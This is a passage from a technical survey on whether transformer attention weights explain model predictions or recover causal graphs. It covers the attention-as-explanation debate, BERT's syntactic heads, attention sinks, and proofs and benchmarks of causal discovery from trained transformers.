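Part of the explanation is plain arithmetic. Take three tokens with the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) give

$$0.45\times1+0.10\times2+0.45\times3=2$$

and the weights (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) also give 2. The middle token gets a tenth of the attention in the first case and nine-tenths in the second. If we erase it and rescale, both sets become (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the output is still 2. So a token can hold 90% of the attention and be removed without any effect.

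The two sets differ by (−0.4, 0.8, −0.4). These numbers add up to zero and contribute nothing to the output, so any multiple of them can be added to the weights as long as no weight turns negative. The weights can vary far more freely in a classifier with two categories, because its final layer reduces each vector to one number, its contribution to the score. A film review of 179 tokens, the average length in one of the datasets, has 179 weights and two constraints: the weights must add up to one and the score must stay the same. That leaves 177 independent ways to change the weights, so it is not surprising that Jain and Wallace found alternatives.

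Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out the general condition for a transformer's attention head. Let $d_s$ be the number of tokens and $d_v$ the length of a value vector. The head's output fixes at most $d_v$ combinations of the weights, and the requirement that they add up to one fixes one more, so

$$\text{free directions}\ \ge\ d_s-d_v-1$$

Whenever $d_s > d_v+1$, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output, except in extreme cases such as a head that puts all its weight on one token. In the example, $d_s=3$ and $d_v=1$, so there is one free direction. In the base version of BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in masked words, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 128 tokens has at least 63 free directions.

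Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no influence on the output, and call the remainder *effective attention*. Both sets of weights in the example have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These entries add up to 0.86 instead of 1, and in other cases some entries are negative, so they are no longer shares of a fixed total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

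This proof allows any positive weights that add up to one, but a network has to compute its weights from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of that restriction in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. If a key has $d_k$ numbers, the table of scores that goes into the softmax has rank at most $d_k$, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most $d_k$ of them. An alternative set of weights counts only if such a table can produce it. The weights are therefore more identifiable than the first proof suggested, though still not always unique, and their identifiability depends heavily on the size of the keys. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest shorter keys or longer value vectors, and found no loss of performance across ten classification datasets.

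### Adversaries that a network can learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, had already raised a similar objection to Jain and Wallace. Attention weights come from a trained part of the network, so alternative weights found separately for each text may be ones that no trained network would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second classifier, with one set of parameters for all texts, to give the same predictions as the first while keeping its attention as different as possible.

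They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap. The two sets in the three-token example are 0.37 apart. On four datasets, the second classifier's attention could be 0.41 to 0.51 away from the original's on average, while its F1 scores were similar and its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.014 to 0.036. A copy trained only to match the original's predictions ended up 0.04 to 0.10 away. So a real network can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that searching one text at a time had made this look easier than it is.

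They also tested whether the classifiers needed attention. When they gave every word equal weight, F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on business and world news, and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. They wrote, "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it," and dropped the two news datasets. This was reasonable, since shuffling attention weights tells us little when the classifier doesn't need them.

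Their last test handed fixed attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word on its own. The table gives its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
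| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed well with the original weights and mostly poorly with the adversary's. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about the link between words and predictions. It does seem to pick out words that are informative by themselves, but this reflects associations in the data and doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words. The adversary's encoder may have moved the evidence into the vectors of other words, where the simple network can't use it. These adversaries were also more extreme than the ones above, at a distance of about 0.6, and on diabetes the adversary's own F1 had dropped to 0.690.

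Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace want the weights to identify the inputs responsible for a prediction, which a heat map can't do if other weights would have given the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. If an explanation only has to be plausible, alternatives are no objection, and the right test is to ask people whether they find it plausible, which Jain and Wallace didn't do. The two sides are closer on faithfulness than their titles suggest. If an explanation has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the test with alternative weights in principle, and say that their own adversaries should make researchers hesitate.

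*Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes experiments by Vashishth and colleagues in which attention did correlate with measures of importance across a range of tasks, but warns that all the conclusions in this dispute rest on a few architectures. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still offers attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation. It supports this by removing the most attended sentences and checking whether the prediction changes. This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about the model, provided that removing other sentences changes the prediction less.

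### Attention and grammar

Other researchers asked whether attention matches the structure of language, regardless of how the model uses it. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a crude parser that links every word to the other word with the most attention. They compared these links with grammatical links that linguists had marked in newspaper text, such as the link from a verb to its object. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) did much the same with larger models and another collection of sentences, but ignored the direction of the links.

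Many grammatical links join words at a typical distance, so both groups compared the heads with a rule that always picks the word at one fixed distance. The table shows the accuracy in per cent of the best head for each relation:

| Relation | Clark: head | Clark: fixed distance | Htut: head | Htut: fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the" and its noun) | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
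| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

The match is impressive for objects and determiners, since nobody had trained BERT on grammar. For adjectives, most of the accuracy comes from position. This is even more true of compound nouns, where Clark and colleagues' best head scored 70.4% and the fixed-distance baseline scored 70.2%.

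No single head parses whole sentences. The best one found 34.5% of all links, compared with 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word. Htut and colleagues built complete trees from each head's weights and gave the method the correct root of every sentence, but it did little better than a tree that always branches to the right. The information about links is spread over many heads. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to combine all the heads with standard word vectors, it found 77% of the links, compared with 58% for word vectors and distances without attention.

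These results describe what the weights contain. Neither group removed a head to test whether BERT's predictions depend on it, and Clark and colleagues say that a head that has learned a grammatical relation interests them even if a given task doesn't always use it. The grammar is also the linguists' analysis of the finished sentence rather than a data-generating graph, so a match with it is no evidence that the head has found causes.

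### Tokens that soak up attention

BERT's input has a separator token, which carries no meaning of its own, at the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators. If attention were spread evenly, two separators in a 128-token text would together get about 1/64 of it. Researchers now call such tokens *attention sinks*.

The separators' own attention went almost entirely to themselves and each other, so they weren't collecting much of a summary of the passage for other heads to use. Clark and colleagues think that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply. In the head that links objects to their verbs, for instance, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. Softmax forces the weights to add up to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when the function doesn't apply. The gradients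 fit this account, since they show that from layer 5 on, changing the weight on a separator barely changed BERT's output. Brunner and colleagues got a compatible result when they computed effective attention, because the peak at the separator disappeared.

A sink can still matter by limiting how much the other tokens contribute. Suppose it holds 90% of the weight and its value vector is close to zero. It adds almost nothing itself, but it leaves the other tokens with a combined weight of only 10%. Erasing it and rescaling, as Serrano and Smith did with their classifiers, would make the others ten times as strong. The same large weight can therefore look useless in one test and essential in another, and neither result means that the separator's content is important.

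### Attention in current language models

The exact figures from 2019 don't apply to today's models, which stack many attention layers and have no LSTM, but the arithmetic still does because it depends only on sizes. A head with value vectors of length 128 attending to 10,000 tokens has at least 9,871 free directions before accounting for the limits set by queries and keys. Today's models also still mix information between positions. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT, a token's own contribution to its vector shrinks from layer to layer, though it usually remains the largest single contribution. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, give such mixing as their reason for using gradient-based scores instead of raw attention to interpret time-series models.

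Recent experiments on language models also suggest that attention weights can be a poor guide to behaviour, though the experiments are small or coarse. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the forbidden word, that word received 0.011 of the attention when the model used it and 0.012 when it complied, while "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These figures are averages over heads and layers, which could hide a difference in a few important heads. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted into a model's context. Only one kind affected behaviour, and it was not the kind that received the most attention. The comparison covered 36 matched cases and a single layer.

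Researchers also still build graphs from attention maps. In *CausalGaze*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the maps of three language models, each with about seven billion parameters, to detect false answers. They note that the raw maps contain many unrelated connections, and they filter the edges by what they call causal sensitivity, which is an edge's weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. But the loss is computed for their detector, a separate network that reads the maps. Changing an edge in the detector's input changes its verdict but not the language model's answer, so the remaining edges show what the detector relies on.

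## Transformers trained on sequences with a known causal graph

The best support for reading attention causally comes from experiments in which researchers generate the training sequences from a known causal graph. They can compare the trained weights with the graph and, in simple settings, prove that training makes the two match.

### A hidden graph over positions

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, designed a task with a known causal graph. The graph, which is hidden from the model, gives each position in a sequence at most one parent, an earlier position whose token it depends on. The graph stays the same for all sequences, but for each new sequence the generator randomly chooses how likely each token is to appear given its parent's token. The generator then picks the last token at random, and the model has to predict the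 next token, which depends on the last one through the same probabilities.

The model can learn the rule from the sequence only if it can match each token to its parent. In the first layer of a small two-layer transformer, each token attends to its parent and copies it. In the second, the last token attends to all tokens whose parent has the same value as the last token, and averages them. If the last token is B, and the three earlier tokens that had a B as their parent were C, C and A, the model predicts C with probability two-thirds. In the trained models, the part of the first attention matrix that compares positions converged to the adjacency matrix of the hidden graph. When each position's parent is simply the one before it, this solution is an *induction head*, a mechanism that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts what came next.

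### Why the parent stands out

To explain this result, Nichani and colleagues calculated the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. For a token and its parent, the gradient contains their χ² mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero if two variables are independent:

$$I_{\chi^2}(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}\frac{\left(P(a,b)-P(a)P(b)\right)^2}{P(a)P(b)}$$

The corresponding term is smaller for every other earlier position. This follows from the *data processing inequality*: if W is related to Z only through Y, then W can't carry more information about Z than Y does. In a graph with one parent per position, the other earlier tokens are related to a token only through its parent.

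For example, if the alphabet has two letters and each token copies its parent's letter nine times in ten, the term is 0.64 for the parent and 0.51 for the grandparent. It is also 0.51 for an earlier sibling, which has the same parent but no effect on the token. The parent's weight therefore grows fastest, and by the end of training the parent gets nearly all of the attention.

When a position has no parent, the gradient for its attention weights is about zero, so its attention stays evenly spread. For example, if the tenth position has no parent, it ends up with a weight of 0.1 on each of the first ten positions, including itself, and none of these weights represents an edge in the causal graph.

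The proof needs strong assumptions. Parents always come before their children, there are no hidden variables, and no position has more than one parent. Every token must have some minimum chance of following every other, and the parent's value must affect the child's. The transformer is also simplified to only attention layers, and all but two blocks of its weights are fixed in a pattern that Nichani and colleagues had seen in fully trained models. They train the two blocks one after the other, on the exact expected loss instead of a finite sample.

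Nichani and colleagues point out that this training mimics the Chow–Liu algorithm, a classic discovery method that builds a tree by linking the variables with the highest mutual information. So on data for which that method gives the right answer, gradient descent can carry it out without anyone programming it in.

### Several parents and changing graphs

The argument fails when a token has two or more parents. Suppose a token depends strongly on A and weakly on B, and another token is a near-copy of A. The near-copy can carry more information about the token than B does, even though B is a parent and the near-copy is not. Nichani and colleagues trained transformers with several heads on graphs with two or three parents per position, and each head learned to attend to a different parent, but they had no proof for this case.

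Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, use a training objective that ties each attention head to a different parent-child relationship. They warn that with ordinary mutual information as the objective, several heads can end up attending to the same parent. They prove that under their objective the attention scores converge to the graph's adjacency matrix, provided these relationships are all distinct. Their method is a graph-discovery algorithm built from attention, so the proof doesn't show that a transformer trained only to predict would find all the parents.

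In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) fixed the rule and varied the graph, the reverse of the original task. Their model is given several example sequences from one graph and must infer the parents before predicting a new sequence. They show that a two-layer transformer can do this by Bayesian model averaging, with each attention weight equal to the probability that a given token is the parent. Suppose that, under the nine-in-ten copying rule, one candidate matched the child in nine of ten examples and the only other candidate matched it in seven. The first is 81 times as likely to be the parent, so it gets 98.8% of the attention. Trained models came close to this solution, and their second-layer attention identified the true parents. For continuous data, they found that their type of transformer can't represent the exact calculation, although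 it still predicted well.

Other results on whether ordinary training finds causes are mixed. *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training* identifies conditions, including strong correlations among the causes, under which a simplified transformer relies almost entirely on causes and ignores misleading effects. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) shows that a transformer with hand-set weights can run a causal discovery solver, but the ordinary attention models trained for comparison didn't do so reliably.

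### A theorem about derivatives

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, by Wang and colleagues, makes a broader claim about models that forecast several time series at once, such as readings from a set of sensors, and allows any number of causes. The edges come from derivatives instead of attention weights. Each derivative measures how much the forecast for one series changes when a past value of another series changes slightly.

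The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- **A1, conditional exogeneity.** Once we know a variable's direct causes, its unmeasured influences are unrelated to the other past values. This allows some hidden variables, but not those that make a non-cause useful for prediction.
- **A2, no same-time effects.** Every cause acts with a delay of at least one time step.
- **A3, a long enough window.** The model's input reaches back far enough to include all direct causes.
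- **A4, causal faithfulness.** No real dependence disappears through exact cancellation.

Under these assumptions and some smoothness conditions, series $j$ directly affects series $i$ after $\ell$ steps exactly when

$$H=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(X_{i,t}\mid \text{past})}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\right)^2\right]>0$$

Here $p$ is the true probability density of the next value given everything in the window. The derivative measures how much this density changes when one past value changes and the others stay fixed.

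The proof has two steps. First, $H$ is zero exactly when the density doesn't depend on that past value, which means that the value and the outcome are independent given the rest of the past. Second, this independence holds exactly when the edge is missing, because A1 and the structure of the model guarantee it if the past value isn't a direct cause, and A4 rules it out if it is. The direction of each edge is known because the inputs all precede the outcome.

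A two-variable example shows what the derivative adds to correlation. Let

$$X_t=0.8X_{t-1}+e_t,\qquad Y_t=0.5Y_{t-1}+0.6X_{t-1}+n_t$$

with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. X affects Y, but Y doesn't affect X. Because the noise has variance 1, each $H$ is the square of the corresponding coefficient:

| Past value and outcome | Correlation | $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Past X, present X | 0.80 | 0.64 |
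| Past X, present Y | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Past Y, present Y | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Past Y, present X | 0.51 | 0 |

Past Y correlates with present X because both depend on earlier values of X. Once the model has the previous value of X, past Y adds no information about present X, so the derivative with respect to past Y is zero and the false edge from Y to X disappears.

### From the theorem to a graph

The true density is unknown in practice, so Wang and colleagues train a transformer to forecast the next value by minimizing squared error. They then use *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes a prediction backwards through the network and gives each input a share of it as a score. Their version computes the score by multiplying each input by a modified gradient. They average the absolute scores over many time points and, for each series, take the $k$ highest-scoring past values as its causes.

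$H$ in the theorem would detect a past value that affects only the spread of the next value, for example by making a series more volatile without moving its average. This readout would miss it, because the best squared-error forecast doesn't change with that past value, so the forecast's gradient with respect to it is zero. Wang and colleagues suggest other training objectives for such data.

In one-layer transformers, raw attention weights gave fairly accurate graphs and agreed well with the relevance scores. In deep transformers, they gave little information about the graph, although deeper models with the gradient-based readout did better on nonlinear data and long delays. This fits the evidence from text classifiers and BERT.

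Wang and colleagues checked the relevance scores against the model's behaviour by changing each input by one standard deviation and measuring the effect on the forecasts. The effects correlated strongly with the scores, but this supports only a claim about the model.

The simulated data had 10 to 100 series, usually with delays of up to five steps. The competing methods included three relatives of methods described earlier: PCMCI adapts the PC algorithm to time series, while DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM do the same for NOTEARS and LiNGAM. The fourth in the table, TCDF, is a convolutional network with attention. The scores are F1:

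| Data | Transformer | VAR-LiNGAM | DYNOTEARS | PCMCI | TCDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 series | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Linear, 100 series | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Linear, delays up to 50 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Nonlinear, 100 series | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Nonlinear, noise inside the mechanism | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
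| Linear, graph changes once, 100,000 steps | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The transformer is never far from the best method, and it is clearly the best on several of the harder problems. More data helps, though slowly in the hardest cases. When the graph changed once during the series, F1 rose from 0.62 with 50,000 time steps to 0.79 with a million. With ten different graphs in succession, it rose only from 0.20 to 0.25. In these tests, more varied data made the transformer less accurate at every sample size, although Wang and colleagues describe accuracy as improving with variety. Variety mainly improved the transformer's performance relative to some of the other methods.

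### Knowing how many edges to keep

The simulator gave each series three causes on average, and Wang and colleagues set $k$ to three. This gives their method information it wouldn't have on real data and makes the F1 scores hard to interpret.

With ten series, the rule always selects 30 edges. The reported errors imply that the linear graphs had about 27 true edges on average. The transformer found all of them, and it had roughly three false edges only because the rule required 30. An F1 of 0.95 was therefore the highest possible with this rule.

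PCMCI also found every true edge in the linear data, even with 100 series, where its F1 was only 0.18. It returned about 25, 161, 625 and 2,500 false edges for 10, 25, 50 and 100 series. That is close to 5% of all possible edges each time, as expected from a test that wrongly flags one absent edge in twenty. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline of such methods partly to weaker detection power, but PCMCI missed no true edges in this test. A stricter cut-off, or the same top-three rule, might have removed most of its false edges.

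The transformer's advantage on nonlinear data is more convincing. With 100 series, it found 60% of the true edges, and 56% of the edges it selected were true. DYNOTEARS found 5% of the true edges and VAR-LiNGAM found none. PCMCI found 80%, but again with about 2,500 false edges, so a fair comparison would have both methods select the same number of edges.

Top-$k$ selection requires knowing roughly how many causes a variable has, and that number must be similar for every variable. With $k = 3$, it assigns three causes even to a variable that has none. Wang and colleagues tried values of $k$ from one to five and found that, on linear data, a poor choice noticeably changed the result. Their alternative, a threshold that depends on the number of candidates, lost precision as the window grew.

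Older methods can get the same kind of help. In *Directed brain-body graphs across timescales* (2026), neural Granger causality found 77% of the true edges in a simulated benchmark and wrongly flagged 13% of the absent ones, even though the researchers used the true graph to choose its penalty. The benchmark also contained an edge that depended on the power of a brain signal. None of the established methods found this edge from the signal's averages, but they found it when given the power as an input.

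### Hidden causes and same-time effects

A1 and A2 are the assumptions most likely to fail in real data. Suppose a hidden random pulse reaches sensor A after one time step and sensor B after two, and each sensor adds noise with the same variance as the pulse. A's latest reading then predicts B's next one with a slope of 0.5. The derivative is positive, so the theorem's test gives an edge from A to B even though A has no effect on B, and more data only makes this wrong result more certain.

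Same-time effects cause a similar error. If A affects B within one time step, and A's values persist from one step to the next, A's previous value helps predict B. The model can't use A's current value, so the readout shows a delayed effect instead of an immediate one.

When Wang and colleagues hid variables from the transformer, its F1 fell from 0.95 with none hidden to 0.86 with three, 0.80 with five and 0.60 with ten. They conclude that the transformer tends to learn spurious links. The theory supports this, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule still selected 30 edges when fewer were true. The transformer found every true edge between the observed series, but with ten variables hidden there were only about 13, so at least 17 of the selected edges had to be false, whatever their scores. DYNOTEARS, which doesn't have to select a fixed number of edges, stayed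 at about 0.93.

The proposed fix is to pass the transformer's graph to a conventional method. For hidden causes, Wang and colleagues use L-PCMCI, a version of PCMCI that allows for latent confounders, and restrict its search to the edges that the transformer selected. For same-time effects, they add every possible same-time link to the transformer's graph and use PCMCI+ to test which ones to keep. Both combinations were more accurate than the transformer alone. Part of the gain from L-PCMCI may come from its ability to delete edges, which means the quota no longer fixes their number. The causal conclusions depend on the conventional method's independence tests, while the transformer narrows the search.

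### What the transformer contributes

The theorem doesn't mention attention or layers. It is about the true conditional density, so it applies to any model that fits this density well, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In their own tests, a simple convolutional network performed about as well as the deep transformer in many settings. They also used CausalTime, a benchmark of realistic generated series with reference graphs, and scored the methods by AUROC, which needs no cut-off:

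| Method | Air quality | Traffic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| JRNGC | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Two-layer network without attention | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Transformer | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Neural Granger causality | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| PCMCI | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| TCDF | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

For this benchmark, Wang and colleagues reduced the transformer to one layer and one head and added a penalty that favours sparse gradients. The plain network still beat it on two of the three datasets. The causal conclusion comes from the four assumptions, which give the estimated quantity its causal meaning, and a transformer is one of several ways to estimate that quantity. Transformers may have an advantage on large and varied datasets, but pre-training hasn't yet produced it. Chronos-2, a transformer pre-trained on many time series, forecast new linear data well but gave imperfect graphs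 until Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it.

The basic idea is also older than transformers. X *Granger-causes* Y if the past of X improves forecasts of Y based on Y's own past. White and Lu proved in 2010 that, under conditional exogeneity, the absence of Granger causality is almost the same as the absence of a direct structural effect. Wang and colleagues also assume causal faithfulness, which makes the two equivalent, and add a quantity that one can calculate from a trained network.

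Neural Granger methods replace the traditional linear forecast with a neural network. *UnCLe* (2025) describes the usual procedure as training a network to forecast, then inferring the graph from the trained model. JRNGC, the strongest method on two of the three CausalTime datasets, penalises the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs during training, so it relies on much the same quantity that Wang and colleagues use.

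Earlier attention-based methods also do more than read edges from attention weights. TCDF, from 2019, gives each input series an attention score, then shuffles the values of the promising ones and checks whether the forecast gets worse. In the simulations with ten linear series, all the edges it reported were true, but it found only 47% of the true edges. CausalFormer, from 2024, adds special convolutions to a transformer and extracts the graph by decomposing the trained model's predictions. *Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems* (2026) also reads edges from derivatives, but calls them "neural Granger sensitivity" and states that they don't by themselves establish what an intervention would do. That term is a better description than "causal learner" when nobody has checked the assumptions.

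A more technical objection concerns inputs that are copies of each other. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) considers a series in which the second value is always an exact multiple of the first, say half. One model forecasts from the second value alone. Another adds the term

$$0.5\,(x_2-0.5x_1)$$

which is zero for every input that can occur. The two models therefore make identical forecasts, but the second has a derivative of −0.25 with respect to $x_1$. All four gradient methods in the test reported an influence of $x_1$ for the second model. When the second value also contained noise, the same methods correctly separated direct from indirect influence.

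This doesn't refute the theorem, whose conditions exclude exact copies. The reported influence also correctly describes what the second model computes. But real series often contain near-copies. Successive thermometer readings nearly match, as the greenhouse lamp and its meter do, so the derivatives can point to the wrong delay.

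## Causal graphs read from the attention of pre-trained transformers

Nichani et al. and Wang et al. trained transformers on data from the system whose graph they wanted to recover. It would be more convenient to give a pre-trained transformer a new input and read the causal graph behind that input from the attention. Researchers have tried this with language models and with a model for tabular data.

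### From attention to a graph

Rohekar and colleagues call their method ABCD, short for attention-based causal discovery. It starts from a linear causal model in which every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise:

$$X=GX+U\quad\Rightarrow\quad X=(I-G)^{-1}U$$

Here $G_{ij}$ is the strength of the arrow from variable $j$ to variable $i$, $U$ holds the noise terms and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up the effects along all directed paths. For a chain of three variables in which both arrows have strength 1,

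$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I-G)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-left entry of $G$ is 0 because the first variable has no arrow to the third. The same entry of $(I-G)^{-1}$ is 1 because the first variable affects the third through the second. If the noise terms are independent with variance 1, the covariance matrix of $X$ is $(I-G)^{-1}$ times its transpose.

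An attention head computes its outputs as $Z=AV$, where $A$ is the attention map and $V$ holds one value vector per token. Rohekar and colleagues treat each column of $V$ as one observation of all the tokens. If the tokens' values have covariance $C_V$, the outputs have covariance

$$C_Z=A\,C_V\,A^T$$

They argue that $C_V$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $AA^T$. This has the same form as the covariance of the causal model, with $A$ in place of $(I-G)^{-1}$ and the values in place of the noise. ABCD therefore treats each token as a variable and $AA^T$ as their covariance matrix. It computes partial correlations from this matrix and passes them to an FCI-type discovery algorithm, which returns a partial ancestral graph.

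Theorem 1 of the paper states that the true causal graph of the input belongs to the equivalence class that ABCD finds, if $A$ comes from the deepest layer and the discovery algorithm is sound. The theorem also requires causal faithfulness and the paper's Assumption 1. This assumption is that every training sequence comes from a causal model, whose graph may differ between sequences, and that each token's output vector uniquely identifies that token.

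### Gaps in the derivation

The weakest step is the claim that the values are uncorrelated. Rohekar and colleagues justify it by the independence of the value matrix's columns and the central limit theorem, but that theorem describes how sums approach a normal distribution and doesn't make two tokens' values uncorrelated. The network computes the values by multiplying each token's input vector by a shared weight matrix, so two tokens with similar input vectors would get similar values even if the matrix's entries were independent random numbers. $C_V$ would be proportional to the identity only if all the input vectors were perpendicular and equally long, which is unlikely in a deep layer, after earlier layers have mixed the tokens.

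The error can hide a strong association. Suppose each of two tokens attends only to itself, and their values correlate at 0.8. Their outputs then also correlate at 0.8, but $AA^T$ is the identity matrix, so ABCD finds no link. Anyone with the model could measure $C_V$ instead of assuming it. That would give the right covariance for the outputs, but the outputs are still activations inside the network.

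Finding a causal model that matches $AA^T$ doesn't mean much either, because any covariance matrix without exact redundancies matches a linear causal model for every order of the variables. The attention of an untrained network would therefore have matching causal models too. For a given order, regressing each variable on those before it gives the coefficients for the model's arrows. Three tokens, for example, have six orders, each with at least one matching model.

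The graph's causal meaning has to come from Theorem 1, whose proof has a gap. Since each output vector identifies its token, Rohekar and colleagues conclude that the tokens and the output vectors have the same causal graph. But suppose the earlier layers gather all the context, and each token in the last layer attends almost only to itself. The output vectors can still identify their tokens, so Assumption 1 can hold, yet $AA^T$ is close to the identity and ABCD returns a graph with no links, whatever the true graph is. The theorem also needs the premise that the correlations in $AA^T$ match those the causal model would produce. Good predictions don't guarantee this, because different attention weights can give the same output.

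Rohekar and colleagues use the last layer because it is the last place where tokens can influence one another, and they treat the earlier layers as setting the noise terms. This fits poorly with the assumption that the values are uncorrelated, since the earlier layers also pass information between tokens. Wang and colleagues found that raw attention gives little information about the learned structure in deep transformers.

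Attention is known to match a causal graph in the experiments of Nichani and colleagues, but there each token attended to its parent, so $A$ resembled $G$ and not $(I-G)^{-1}$. In a chain of three, the first token attends to itself, the second to the first and the third to the second. The first two rows of $A$ are then identical and the third doesn't overlap with them, so ABCD's formula would link the first two tokens and leave the third isolated. ABCD wouldn't read this attention, which was in the first of two layers, but the example shows that the formula can give the wrong graph even when attention matches the causal graph perfectly.

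It is also unclear what it means for one word to cause another. In a simulated sequence, the generator picks each token according to its parent, so replacing the parent changes the probabilities for the child. The words of a film review mostly reflect an opinion the writer already had, and replacing "bad" with "good" in the finished text doesn't change what the writer wrote next. Causation makes more sense for a list of films someone has watched, because one film may lead to the next and a streaming service could intervene by withholding the first. Rohekar and colleagues accept that the graph may have no causal meaning in some cases, and suggest reading it in those cases as a record of which tokens are conditionally independent.

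### Reviews, films and board games

Rohekar and colleagues tested ABCD as a way to explain the predictions of a BERT film-review classifier and a film recommender. The true graph was unknown in both tests. Their search starts from the prediction's neighbours in the learned graph, removes a small set of tokens, reruns the model, and stops when the prediction changes. For reviews of 60 tokens, it removed 3.5 tokens on average, compared with 13.1 for a search guided by raw attention and 6.4 for a refined version of that search. For the recommender, it found a smaller set than the raw-attention search did in about a quarter of the viewing sessions and a larger one in about a tenth.

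Removing tokens and rerunning the model gives good evidence of whether those tokens mattered to the model, even if the graph is wrong. But the search tries single tokens first, then pairs, and so on, so it favours small explanations regardless of the graph. A fair test of the graph would run the same search with a random graph and compare the results.

A follow-up, *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024), adapts the method to GPT models, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. It divides each row of the attention map by its diagonal entry and equates the result with $(I-G)^{-1}$, again assuming uncorrelated noise. If a head attends evenly to all permitted tokens, this gives exactly the matrix of the three-variable chain above. The resulting graph then shows each token causing the next, even though the head makes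 no distinction between tokens. Nichani and colleagues also found even attention at positions without a parent.

They tested the method with sequences of random legal moves on two existing models, one trained on about 132,000 Othello games and the other on 2.9 million chess games. They scored how clearly the independence tests separated linked tokens from unlinked ones, and found that the models were more likely to produce a legal move when this score was high. The scores for legal and illegal moves differed significantly at sequence lengths of 15 to 22 moves when they used all the tests, but only at length 20 when they used pairwise attention alone. Removing heads with low scores also did less damage than removing heads with high scores. The score is therefore related to the models' performance, though it may simply be lower when a position is unfamiliar.

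Such edges can rarely be checked, but board games allow it because the rules determine which earlier moves made a later one possible. Rohekar and colleagues show a learned graph that fits the first four moves of one Othello game, and a similar example from chess. However, in their statistics they count legal moves, not correct edges.

*SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) avoids attention by testing whether an event changes a pre-trained model's predicted probabilities, given the events before it. This needs no assumption about value vectors, and Math proves that the errors shrink as the model's predictions improve. Math calls every large next-token model a causal discovery engine "for free", but the proof also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which better prediction can't ensure.

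### A probe of TabPFN

TabPFN is a transformer for tables, pre-trained on synthetic datasets generated by structural causal models. Given a new table in which some rows have labels, it predicts the missing labels in one pass, without further training. Because all its training data came from causal models, it might infer a table's causal graph while predicting the labels.

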